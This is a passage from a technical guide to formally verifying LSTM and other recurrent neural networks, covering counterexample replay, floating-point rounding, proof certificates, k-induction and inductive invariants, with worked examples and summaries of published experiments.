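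Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, provide some evidence that carrying information from each step to the next speeds up verification. They checked three feed-forward ReLU controllers this way, including one for a pendulum, and verified significantly more steps in the same time than ReluPlex, an SMT solver for ReLU networks. They credit both the reuse and their direct handling of "or" conditions, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

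The record helps to identify the problem when progress slows.

| What the record shows | Likely problem | What to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variables grow faster than in proportion to k | the encoding repeats earlier steps | share c and h between steps |
| Bounds stay narrow, but each step multiplies the time | search | remove binaries with ranges, or split the few free inputs |
| Bounds widen until they cross the safety limit | looseness | tune the bounding planes, split early gates, or retrain with a smaller λ |

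The target horizon for an LSTM should cover the delay before harm and be longer than the recovery time, which Yoshihara and colleagues define as the number of steps until the output returns to within a chosen tolerance of its undisturbed value. With a shorter horizon, the check may end while an early disturbance is still affecting the output. When λ is below 1, they can compute an upper limit on the recovery time from the weights alone.

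The engineer should fix the stopping rule before starting. A reasonable rule is to stop as soon as one of these holds:

- Running the real network confirms a violation.
- The check has reached the target horizon.
- The expected time for the next step exceeds the remaining budget.
- The bounds on the output are no tighter than those that follow from |h| < 1, and the exact solver has also run out of time.

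Multiplying the latest solving time by the recent growth factor gives a simple estimate of the next one. In the lunar lander test with the π/30 limit, solving took 396 seconds at step 10 and had been growing by a factor of about 1.5 per step, so step 11 would take roughly 600 seconds. If time runs out before the step 11 check finishes, the proof covers ten steps.

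## Checking a reported violation and stating what a proof covers

A solver checks the constraints, but the engineer needs to know about the deployed program. If the solver reports a violation, running that program on the reported inputs usually shows whether the violation is real. A "safe" verdict covers infinitely many runs, so testing cannot confirm it, and its value depends on stating precisely what the solver proved.

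### Searching for a violation before using a solver

Running the network on many inputs takes little compute and needs no encoding, so this search should come first. In the one-unit network, about 2 percent of the allowed input pairs break the limit h ≤ 0.6 at step 2, so a hundred random pairs will probably include at least one of them.

Violations are often much rarer, and gradient ascent then helps find them. It measures how the output changes with each input, then moves the inputs to bring the output closer to the limit. At the starting point (0, 0), $h_2$ rises at a rate of 0.46 with x₁ and 0.37 with x₂. Raising both inputs to their maximum values gives (1, 1), which breaks the limit. For larger LSTMs, backpropagation, the standard training procedure, computes these rates through all the time steps.

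Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, compared these kinds of search on a simulated steam condenser. Its controller was a recurrent network, though not an LSTM, with six state values and tanh-type functions. The steam flow could vary between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. Their gradient method simulates a run, finds the moment when it comes closest to a violation, then works backwards in time to calculate how the inputs should change. Each search had 50 attempts of up to 60 seconds.

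| Search | Attempts that found a violation | Average simulations | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | 0 | 600 | over 60 s |
| Simulated annealing | 0 | 600 | over 60 s |
| Random sampling with gradients | 50 | 87 | 15.8 s |
| Simulated annealing with gradients | 50 | 62 | 13.1 s |

Simulated annealing is a random search that usually moves to better inputs but sometimes accepts worse ones. Gradient search alone, started from three constant inputs, also failed to find a violation, though it brought the pressure to within about 0.0003 of the limit. This is only one system, but the result suggests restarting the gradient search from many random points.

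If the search finds nothing, the result is statistical. Liang and colleagues give the number of random samples needed to estimate the share of violating runs to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For ε = δ = 0.01, this is 26,492 samples. The estimate applies only to the distribution that produced the samples. If 0.01 percent of runs violated the property, a sample of this size would contain no violations about 7 percent of the time.

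A solver can find violations that gradient-based attacks miss, and it can also prove that no violation exists. In *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (2022), which concerns non-recurrent networks, a verifier found 49,978 counterexamples, while the strongest of three gradient attacks found 27,703. Direct search is faster, however. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) reports finding violations in feed-forward networks orders of magnitude faster than leading verifiers.

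In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues combine the two approaches for networks that classify strings of symbols. They learn a finite automaton that imitates the network, model-check the automaton, and run each counterexample on the network. If the network does not make the error, they use the string to correct the automaton. The method found misclassified strings faster than random sampling. Loops in the automaton often revealed families of similar errors.

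### Replaying a reported violation

When a solver returns a violation, the engineer should replay it as follows.

1. Take only the initial state, the inputs and any free choices of the environment, such as gusts of wind, from the solver's answer. Ignore its values for gates, later states and outputs.
2. Convert these numbers to the format that the deployed program accepts, and check that they still satisfy the input constraints.
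3. Run the deployed program, including its preprocessing. In a closed loop, let the environment compute all later inputs.
4. Check the original property at every step and record by how much the run meets or breaks it.
5. Repeat the run in higher precision and compare the two.

The organizers of the 2025 verification competition used the same principle as step 1. Some tools' counterexample files gave no outputs or gave outputs that differed from the network's, so Kaulen and colleagues discarded all reported outputs and recomputed them from the inputs with onnxruntime, a program that runs networks stored in the ONNX format.

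Step 2 matters because storing a reading as a 32-bit floating-point number can push it outside its allowed range. For example, the nearest such number to 0.1 is slightly larger than 0.1, so a reading at an upper limit of 0.1 would exceed that limit once stored. Moving the stored value to the next representable number inside the range solves this.

In a closed loop, the replay should use the original equations of motion as well as the approximate ones used in the constraints. A violation that occurs only with the approximation does not show a fault in the real system.

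To classify the result, let m be the amount by which the high-precision run violates the property (m is negative if the property holds). Let r be an estimate of the numerical error in the deployed program's output.

| Result | Condition | Example from the one-unit network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed | m > r | With the limit h ≤ 0.6, the input (1, 0.7) gives 0.618. |
| Spurious | m < −r | A relaxation reports h < −0.3 at step 2, but no input gives less than −0.181. |
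| Within rounding error | m between −r and r | The limit lies 10⁻⁸ from the largest output, about 0.643, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. |

The engineer can replay a few points from an inconclusive interval box in the same way.

### What to do with each result

After confirming a violation, the engineer should first check whether the inputs could occur in practice. If no real sensor could produce them, the input set needs another constraint, such as a limit on how fast a reading can change. If they could occur, one option is to restrict the system, for example by clipping the inputs to a range that the solver has proved safe. The deployed program must then include the clipping.

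The other option is to retrain the network with the counterexample added to its training data. This doesn't always work. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023), some repairs ran out of time and others failed to remove the counterexamples. Retraining also changes the weights, so the earlier proofs no longer apply and the check has to start again at k = 1.

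For a spurious violation, the engineer should compare the solver's values for gates and states with those from the replay. The operation where they differ most is a good candidate for a split or a tighter bound. Excluding only the reported input helps little, since the solver can return a neighbouring one. If the encoding was supposed to be exact, a difference beyond rounding and solver tolerance means the encoding contains a mistake.

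If a result is within rounding error of the limit, the engineer can raise the solver's precision or reduce its tolerance. If the deployed program itself crosses the limit, the system is unsafe on that computer, even if the high-precision run shows no violation. The practical remedy is to require a margin, for example by proving h ≤ 0.59 when the system needs h ≤ 0.6.

### Real-number constraints and floating-point programs

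The constraints describe arithmetic on real numbers. A computer rounds the result of each operation to fit a fixed number of bits, so the order of operations can change the answer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. The exact answer is 1, but 64-bit arithmetic that rounds downwards gives 0.

Rounding can break a property that holds for all real numbers. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show this for the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. Over the real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003.

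Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to produce wrong classifications. They tested feed-forward image networks with MIPVerify, a MILP-based verifier that is complete in theory. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove that small changes would not alter its label. Then they used MIPVerify to find the changed image closest to a different label and added random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to its pixels.

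Jia and Rinard tested 64 images with five ways of computing the network on CPUs and GPUs. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image that MIPVerify had ruled out. The count ranged from 8 to 32 of the 64 images, depending on the way of computing. They searched for images at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so these numbers do not estimate how often rounding causes errors in normal use.

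CROWN, a verifier based on linear bounds, did not wrongly certify the same darkened handwritten digits, because its bounds were too loose to prove any of them robust. However, Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN produces false robustness proofs. They warn that proving a property for a slightly larger perturbation than needed gives no guarantee unless the margin covers the actual rounding error.

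An LSTM's memory carries rounding errors forward to later steps. The earlier error model, in which each step multiplies the old error by λ, gives a rough estimate of how they accumulate. If each step adds an error of 6 × 10⁻⁸, the total never exceeds 6 × 10⁻⁷ for λ = 0.9, but reaches about 0.017 after 50 steps for λ = 1.25.

*Learning infinite context windows in recurrent architectures via spatial neural computing* (2026) measured how error accumulated in another recurrent model when earlier states were reconstructed from later ones. In one version, the relative error stayed below 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic. In the other, it grew by a factor of 1.42 per step and passed 10⁻³ after 44 steps. With 64-bit arithmetic, the error still passed 10⁻³, but not until step 101.

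Small devices often use fixed-point numbers, which keep the same number of binary digits after the point. *Recurrent Neural Networks Hardware Implementation on FPGA* (2015) tested an LSTM on a programmable chip using 16-bit numbers with eight bits after the point. The average error was 3.9 percent in the cell state and 2.8 percent in the hidden state, and it did not build up over time. But 2.8 percent of 0.618 is 0.017, and the input (1, 0.7) breaks the limit of 0.6 by only 0.018.

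*An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) warns that rounding errors can grow arbitrarily large over sequences of unlimited length. With a fixed horizon, the engineer can account for rounding errors in the proof by loosening each equation. For example, a pre-activation may differ from its weighted sum by up to ρ. For a sum of 36 terms in 32-bit arithmetic, setting ρ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ times the sum of the terms' absolute values is enough for any order of addition. The gates and products need similar allowances, and those for the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent depend on the math library.

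### Checking the code itself

A software model checker analyses the source code, including its number formats. The engineer lets the inputs take any value, then restricts them with "assume" statements and states the property with an "assert" statement. The tool searches for an execution that meets every assumption but breaks the assertion. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) does this for feed-forward networks with ESBMC. For an LSTM, the tool would also have to unroll the loop over time steps.

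*Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks* (2020) adds fixed-point arithmetic to ESBMC, including overflow, which occurs when a number is too large for its format. Suppose the code for the one-unit network stores the cell state in a format that runs from −4 to just below 4 and wraps around on overflow. If every input is 1, the cell state should be 3.98 at step 7 and 4.33 at step 8. The code stores 4.33 as −3.67, so the output is about −0.73 instead of 0.73. A proof based on real-number constraints would miss this failure because those constraints don't model the wraparound.

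Checking code takes a lot of time and memory. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs, from single activation functions to whole networks, with limits of 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11 percent of the programs and wrong ones on 3 percent.

The programs closest to an LSTM were 80 checks of small Hopfield networks, which are recurrent networks that restore corrupted patterns. The networks had 4 to 64 units and ran for one to four steps. On average, the tools solved only 5.9 percent of these checks correctly. CBMC gave 36 of the tools' 38 correct answers, but also all 24 of their wrong ones.

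All 121 of CBMC's wrong verdicts across the full test were false alarms, which a replay can expose. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of declaring unsafe programs safe, in ten cases. For programs that call mathematical functions, supplying the functions' source code removed almost all of CBMC's errors.

The tools did better on single layers with 2 to 10 values, solving 42 percent of the checks on average. It therefore makes more sense to use them on pieces of an LSTM program, for example to check the sigmoid routine or to look for overflow in one step. Real-number constraints that allow for rounding can then cover the full sequence.

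### Stating what a "safe" verdict covers

A proof depends on seven things, and a change to any of them can invalidate it.

| Item | What to record |
| --- | --- |
| Weights | the exact file and its checksum, since exporting weights as rounded decimals changes the network |
| Input set | every range and every constraint between steps, in the same units as the data |
| Initial states | zero, or the full set of allowed values of c and h |
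| Environment model | the equations, their approximation errors and the allowed disturbances, or "none" for an open loop |
| Horizon | the steps at which the property holds, and the length of a step in seconds |
| Arithmetic | real numbers or a specific number format, with the library and processor if they matter |
| Solver | its version, tolerance and rounding method, and whether an independent program checked the proof |

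The following statement is for an imaginary LSTM with eight units that estimates the charge of a battery.

> In real-number arithmetic, the network with the weights in file W (checksum C) keeps its estimate within 0.049 of the estimate for recording R at each of steps 1 to 7, for every sequence whose readings all lie within 0.01 of R, when the hidden and cell states start at zero. The estimates do not affect the readings, so there is no environment model. Verifier V, version 2.1, obtained this result with 64-bit arithmetic and without outward rounding. No independent program has checked the proof. The battery system requires a limit of 0.05, which leaves a margin of 0.001. On 100,000 test sequences, the deployed 32-bit program differed from a high-precision calculation by at most 0.00001, which suggests but does not prove that the margin covers rounding. The result does not cover later steps,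 other recordings or a network that has not been reset.

The test result appears separately because it is weaker evidence than the proof. If the engineer had allowed for rounding in the constraints, the statement could cover the 32-bit program directly.

### Proof certificates

Solvers are complicated programs and can contain bugs. The 2025 competition gave 10 points for a correct verdict and took away 150 for a wrong one. The organizers usually did not know the correct answer in advance, so when tools disagreed, the organizers accepted a "violated" verdict only if its counterexample was valid. A wrong "safe" verdict could therefore go unnoticed if no other tool found a violation.

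A proof certificate lets a small, separate program check a "safe" verdict. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes certificates as trees. Each branch is a case the solver considered, and each leaf contains a list of weights showing that the linear constraints in that case contradict each other. The method uses the Farkas lemma, which guarantees that such weights exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution.

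The one-unit network at step 1 gives a tree with two leaves. The specification is h ≤ 0.6, so the solver has to rule out h ≥ 0.6. The output is h = 0.731r, with r = tanh(c), and the earlier range calculation gives c ≤ 0.671.

- **Case c ≥ 0:** Here tanh(c) ≤ c, so the constraints include h − 0.731r ≤ 0, r − c ≤ 0, c ≤ 0.671 and −h ≤ −0.6. Multiplying them by 1, 0.731, 0.731 and 1 and adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.11, which is false.
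- **Case c ≤ 0:** Here r ≤ 0. Multiplying h − 0.731r ≤ 0, r ≤ 0 and −h ≤ −0.6 by 1, 0.731 and 1 and adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.6, which is also false.

The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover everything and that the sums are correct. It can do this in exact arithmetic, so the solver's rounding errors no longer matter. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), this approach led to the first certified proof checker for neural network verification, which checks proofs from the SMT-based verifier Marabou.

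*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes Marabou's certificates as supporting several piecewise-linear activation functions. LSTM gates use curved activation functions and multiply each other, so the checker would also have to confirm that inequalities such as tanh(c) ≤ c are true.

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose a certificate with two parts. One part proves that a simplified network is safe, and the other proves that the simplified network covers every behaviour of the original. For an LSTM, the second part could show that the lines and planes enclose every gate and product. Their design simplifies feed-forward networks by merging neurons, and they had not yet implemented it.

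Certificates can also become very large, because the number of cases may grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Even a correct certificate covers only the constraints it starts from, so checking it would not reveal that those constraints swap two gates or use the wrong input range.

### Symptoms and likely causes

In MILP, a verdict can change with the solver's tolerance because solvers may accept a binary variable d that is slightly off, such as 0.00001 instead of 0. In a constraint y ≤ u·d with u = 1,000, this lets y reach 0.01 when it should be 0. Tighter ranges allow a smaller u, which reduces the error.

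| Symptom | Likely causes | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Safe" almost immediately at every k | a vacuous specification, a cell-state range that is too narrow, or a property that holds for any weights | remove the negated property and ask for any run, insert recorded runs, and repeat the check with random weights |
| Candidates never confirm | a loose relaxation, an encoding mistake, missing preprocessing, or an inaccurate environment model | compare the solver's values with the replay, one operation at a time |
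| The verdict changes with solver tolerance | a safety margin smaller than the tolerance, or very large constants in the constraints | tighten the variable ranges and try to prove a stricter limit |
| A violation appears on only one computer | a different order of additions or a different mathematical library | repeat the run in higher precision and compare the outputs at each step |
| A test run breaks a property that the solver called safe | the wrong weights, constraints that exclude a real run, numerical errors, or a solver bug | insert the run's values into the constraints and find the first one that fails |
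| The replay matches at first and then drifts away | growing rounding errors, or a closed-loop action that flips near its threshold | find the first step that differs and rerun from there in higher precision |

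## Extending a proof beyond the horizon

The proof for the imaginary battery network covers only the steps up to step 7, and a longer check would still cover only a fixed number of steps. Suppose the one-unit network from the encoding section must keep h ≤ 0.74. A bounded check returns "safe" for every k, but unrolling further never proves the limit for runs of every length. The output equation does prove it. Since h = σ(1)·tanh(c) and tanh(c) is always below 1, h < σ(1) ≈ 0.731 at every step, whatever the cell state.

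This argument covers one step from an arbitrary state instead of many steps from the initial state. Both k-induction and inductive invariants express the same idea as solver queries.

### k-induction

k-induction needs two queries. With T now including the choice of an allowed input, they are

$$\text{base:}\quad I(s_0)\wedge\bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-2}T(s_i,s_{i+1})\wedge\bigvee_{i=0}^{k-1}\neg P(s_i)$$

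$$\text{step:}\quad \bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1}\bigl(P(s_i)\wedge T(s_i,s_{i+1})\bigr)\wedge\neg P(s_k)$$

The base query is an ordinary bounded check. The step query drops the initial condition and searches for k consecutive safe states followed by an unsafe one. If both are unsatisfiable, the property holds at every time step, because the base query rules out a violation in the first k states and the step query rules out a first violation after them.

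*Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) writes out both queries for neural controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) used k-induction on controllers for communication networks and proved properties that earlier tools could not handle. These are feed-forward controllers. For an LSTM, the arbitrary starting state has to include c and h, which adds 64 free numbers for a network with 32 units.

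A solution of the step query need not be a violation, because it may start from a state that no real run reaches. One example is the one-unit network with the small forget gate, 0.269, and the limit h ≤ 0.6. In runs that start from zero, the output never exceeds 0.587, so the limit always holds. With k = 1, however, the solver can start from h = 0 and c = 10, a cell state that none of these runs reaches. An input of 0 then gives c = 2.69 and h = 0.724, which breaks the limit.

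With k = 2, the proof succeeds because the extra step excludes the impossible starting state. The middle state must satisfy h ≤ 0.6, and since h = 0.731·tanh(c) in that state, its cell state is at most 1.159. The next cell state is at most 0.269 × 1.159 + 0.881 × tanh(1.6) ≈ 1.124, so the next output is at most 0.591.

Sometimes no k is large enough. One example is the earlier network with a forget gate of 0.881, with every input fixed at zero and the safety property h ≤ 0.1. The network starts at zero and stays there, so the property holds. But a tiny positive cell state would grow by about a quarter at each step, and the smaller it is, the longer it would take to push h past 0.1. So for every k, some positive cell state gives k safe steps followed by an unsafe one.

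For a circuit, the engineer can also require all states on the path to differ, which guarantees an answer once k is large enough. An LSTM has infinitely many states, so the same requirement does not guarantee an answer.

### Inductive invariants

In the last example, the set containing only the state c = h = 0 gives a proof at once. The run starts in this set, no step leaves it, and its only state is safe. More generally, the engineer proposes a set Inv of states that contains all the initial ones, which is usually easy to confirm, and sends two queries to the solver:

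$$\mathrm{Inv}(s)\wedge T(s,s')\wedge\neg\mathrm{Inv}(s')\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Inv}(s)\wedge\neg P(s).$$

If both queries are unsatisfiable, no run ever leaves Inv and every state in Inv is safe. A solution to the left query is a step that leaves Inv. A solution to the right query is an unsafe state in Inv, which means Inv is too large. Neither solution proves that the network is unsafe, since a different set might work.

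The queries contain only one copy of the LSTM equations, so a network with 32 units needs 416 equations regardless of how many steps it runs. The difficulty is then finding a suitable set rather than solving a large formula.

### A cell-state bound for runs of any length

For an LSTM, the gate limits supply one such set directly, and it is tighter than the earlier bound of 1/(1 − F) on the cell state. Let F and I be upper limits on the forget and input gates, and G a limit on the magnitude of the candidate. In each component,

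$$|c_t|\le F\,|c_{t-1}|+IG.$$

Suppose F < 1 and $|c_{t-1}|\le B$, where B = IG/(1 − F). Then $|c_t|\le FB+IG=B$, so the interval from −B to B is an inductive invariant. A run that starts outside it approaches it, because

$$|c_t|\le F^t|c_0|+(1-F^t)B.$$

If the output gate is at most O, the hidden state is at most O·tanh(B) in magnitude. Recomputing the gate limits with this smaller range for h may lower B. Yoshihara and colleagues use this method to lower λ, and they prove that every round gives another invariant set for each layer of a stacked LSTM, with each set inside the previous one. The initial state must also lie in the smaller set, which it does if the network starts from zero.

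The rounds can determine whether a proof succeeds. Starting from |h| ≤ 1, the rounds give the following limits for the one-unit network with the small forget gate.

| Round | Limit on the cell state | Limit on the hidden state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.161 | 0.601 |
| 2 | 1.111 | 0.588 |
| 3 | 1.108 | 0.587 |

The calculation narrowly fails to prove the specification h ≤ 0.6 in the first round but proves it in the second, and it needs neither a solver nor unrolling. It uses the exact forget gate because the gate formula of Yoshihara and colleagues would leave the upper bound on h at about 0.68.

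*Robust offset-free constrained Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023) uses the same kind of argument for LSTM states in a control system. It also clips an estimated disturbance to keep it within its range, which is a simple way to build an invariant into a system when the weights do not provide one.

The bound needs F to be strictly below 1. With bounded inputs and the standard equations, such an F always exists, because the pre-activation is finite. It can still be useless. If the largest forget-gate pre-activation is z, then 1/(1 − F) = 1 + eᶻ, which is about 21 for z = 3 and about 22,000 for z = 10. The derivation fails altogether in three cases:

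- An input that affects the forget gate has no limit, so the gate can come arbitrarily close to 1.
- The network has peepholes. The forget gate then depends on the cell state, so F is unknown until c has a bound. With a positive peephole weight, c can grow without limit.
- The stored gate equals exactly 1. A hard sigmoid can reach 1, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds an ordinary sigmoid to 1 once its pre-activation exceeds about 17.

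Interval bounds also ignore how the components vary together, so they can be too wide for a specification that combines several components. Bonassi and colleagues relied on sampled runs because they thought the output bound from their stability condition could be too conservative.

### Time-dependent bounds in place of unrolling

In 2020, Jacoby and colleagues introduced the first general invariant method for recurrent networks. They wrote that unrolling was the only general way to verify such networks at the time. Their method covers ReLU networks, and they left LSTMs and GRUs to future work.

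They replace each memory value with an ordinary input and add one more input, t, for the time step. The result is a feed-forward network only one neuron larger than the original. Linear bounds tie each memory value m to the time:

$$\alpha_l\,(t-1)\le m\le\alpha_u\,(t-1).$$

In the example from the section on specifications, a single ReLU whose memory grows by at most 3 per step, the upper bound is m ≤ 3(t − 1). One query confirms that the bound still holds after another step, since 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t. A second query uses the bound to prove that the output stays below 16 for t up to 5.

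A binary search finds α when there is only one memory unit. If the bound is not preserved from one step to the next, the program loosens it, and if the bound is too weak to prove the property, the program tightens it. Finding bounds for several units in one layer is harder, because loosening the bound on one can break the proof for another. Jacoby and colleagues therefore use MILP to find all the bounds of a layer together.

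On a small speaker-recognition network, their tool RnnVerify settled a query with 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues had not finished after 24 hours. On six larger networks, RnnVerify proved 1,919 of 2,850 robustness queries, with a median time of 5.4 seconds, and left the other 931 undecided. Each query allowed changes of up to 0.01 to an input that stayed constant over time, and compared the correct label only with the runner-up.

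The number of proofs depended heavily on the width of the recurrent layers. The table shows how many of 25 inputs RnnVerify proved robust.

| Memory units, by layer | 2 steps | 4 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 and 2 | 25 | 23 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 and 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

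With eight units in one layer, the method barely worked by step 4. Jacoby and colleagues explain that the linear bounds keep widening with t, while the actual memory values usually do not grow much. They also trace a few irregular results to numerical instability in the solvers. Some of RnnVerify's proofs may be wrong, given the violations that Tran and colleagues found.

The method still has a horizon, because a bound that grows with t can prove a fixed limit only until the bound exceeds it. In the example above, 3t passes 16 at step 6. A constant bound would often suit an LSTM's cell state better. In the one-unit network with the large forget gate, the linear bound is 0.849t and the constant bound is 7.12, so the constant bound is tighter from step 9 onwards.

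### Searching for an invariant in a closed loop

Hosseini and Lomuscio gave the first sound method for proving "always C" for ReLU recurrent agents in a closed loop. They use C itself as the candidate invariant. Their algorithm collects every action the agent could take while C holds and checks that C still holds after each one. Like k-induction with k = 1, it cannot prove properties that hold but are not inductive.

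Hosseini and colleagues extended this in 2025 to all of linear temporal logic, also for ReLU agents. They proved that the unbounded problem is undecidable in general, so any correct method must sometimes fail to give an answer. Their algorithm for "always" properties runs two searches side by side.

The search for a minimal invariant starts from the initial states and adds the states reachable in one step, then two, and so on. If a step adds no new states, the set collected so far is an invariant. The search for a maximal invariant starts from every state, reachable or not, and applies the step function repeatedly. If all the states that remain after some number of steps are safe, only the earlier steps of runs from the initial states still need checking.

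The maximal search works well for the one-unit network. One step from any state is enough to prove h ≤ 0.74. With the small forget gate, five steps are enough to prove h ≤ 0.6 if the search starts with cell states up to 20 in magnitude. The minimal search would never finish, because the largest reachable cell state keeps rising towards 1.108 and every step adds new states. This problem is probably common, since LSTM states often approach a limit without reaching it.

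Hosseini and colleagues tested the algorithm on three cart-pole controllers, searching up to depth 9 with a time limit of 10,000 seconds. The pole's angle had to stay below a limit forever, and the cart had to stay near the centre.

| Controller | π/40 | π/30 | π/20 | π/10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 units | violated, 2.7 s | violated, 2.3 s | violated, 2.0 s | violated, 2.3 s |
| 32 units | proved, 41.3 s | unknown at depth 9 | ended at depth 8, 7,571 s | unknown at depth 9 |
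| two layers of 16 | proved, 9.8 s | proved, 5.3 s | proved, 9.3 s | proved, 11.7 s |

The search found invariants for the two-layer controller at depth 1 or 2, which shows that unbounded proofs can be quick. However, the printed results for 32 units appear inconsistent. A pole that never passes π/40 never passes the looser limits either, so the proof at π/40 should also cover the rest of the row. But the π/20 search ended early without an invariant, which suggests a violation and would contradict that proof. These results are therefore weak evidence about how well the method works on wider networks.

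To refute the claim that a system eventually reaches a goal, Hosseini and colleagues search for a lasso, a run that returns to one of its earlier states without having reached the goal and can therefore loop forever. The table shows where each method can help, though any method may return "unknown".

| Property | Can prove it | Can refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| always C | invariant | bounded check |
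| eventually C | bounded check | lasso, or an invariant that excludes C |
| C until D | bounded check | bounded check, lasso, or an invariant that excludes D |

The paper's lasso algorithm, as printed, can report a lasso where none exists. It reports one when the set of states reachable at one step overlaps the set reachable at another, but different runs may reach the shared state at those two steps. For example, if x starts between 0 and 5 and grows by 1 at each step, the sets for steps 0 and 1 overlap, yet no run repeats a state. An implementation has to require that both visits occur in the same run.

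Lassos also need an exact encoding, because a relaxation can create overlaps that the real system does not have. Lassos are therefore a poor fit for LSTMs, which are usually encoded with relaxations. A solver that returns only "δ-sat" has the same problem, since a run that nearly returns to an earlier state may later diverge from the loop.

### Learning an automaton from the network

Khmelnitsky and colleagues, who tested their method on LSTMs, do not use the update equations. Their search for misclassified strings, described earlier, learns a finite automaton from the network and uses it as a surrogate. The specification, which defines which strings the network may accept, is also a finite automaton, so a model checker can compare the two automata for strings of every length.

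If the surrogate meets the specification, the program draws random strings to look for any that the LSTM accepts and the surrogate rejects.

A reported error is always real, because the program first confirms it on the LSTM, but "satisfied" is only a statistical verdict. It means that, with confidence 1 − γ, the probability that the LSTM wrongly accepts a random string is below ε. Khmelnitsky and colleagues set both ε and γ to 0.0005. The verdict has no fixed horizon, but it depends on the distribution of the strings. Each additional symbol makes a string less likely, so errors that appear only in very long strings add little to the probability of wrong acceptance.

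They compared three methods on 138 specifications for 30 randomly generated tasks, with a limit of ten minutes each.

| Method | Errors found | Average time | Average length of the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random strings | 122 | 92 s | 111 |
| Learn a full automaton, then check it | 30 | 444 s | 7 |
| Check while learning | 109 | 21 s | 11 |

Checking while learning missed some errors that testing random strings found, but it was more than four times as fast and its counterexamples were a tenth as long. Short errors can also be used to find longer ones. In one case the LSTM wrongly accepted the string abcee, and the surrogate had a loop on abce. The LSTM misclassified every string made by repeating abce up to 100 times before the final e, the longest of which had 401 symbols. The program found such loops for 81 of the 109 errors.

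For an LSTM that reads sensor values, the engineer would have to divide the readings into a finite set of symbols and pick a value to represent each symbol. The result would cover only sequences of those values.

### How far this reaches for LSTMs

The interval invariants are proved for LSTMs, and automaton learning has been tried on LSTMs. The experiments described here with k-induction, time-dependent bounds, lassos and invariant searches all used feed-forward or ReLU recurrent networks.

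The k-induction queries don't require ReLUs, though, and an engineer could add the interval limits as assumptions about the starting state. For the small forget gate and h ≤ 0.6, the first-round limit c ≤ 1.161 makes k = 1 enough. The next cell state is then at most 1.124, a bound that previously took two steps to reach. The queries can also use relaxed gates, since an unsatisfiable relaxed query is still a proof.

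The obstacle is the width of the starting set. The LSTM proofs over four or seven steps described earlier allowed input changes of around 0.01 from a known initial state, so the gate values hardly changed. An induction step has to allow every cell state within its limits. If a forget gate can lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9 and a cell state between −7 and 7, the McCormick planes are off from the true product by 2.45 at the centre of these ranges after a single step. The query is short, but solving it may take a lot of splitting. A smaller F narrows the starting set and shrinks the error that the old cell state carries into the next step.
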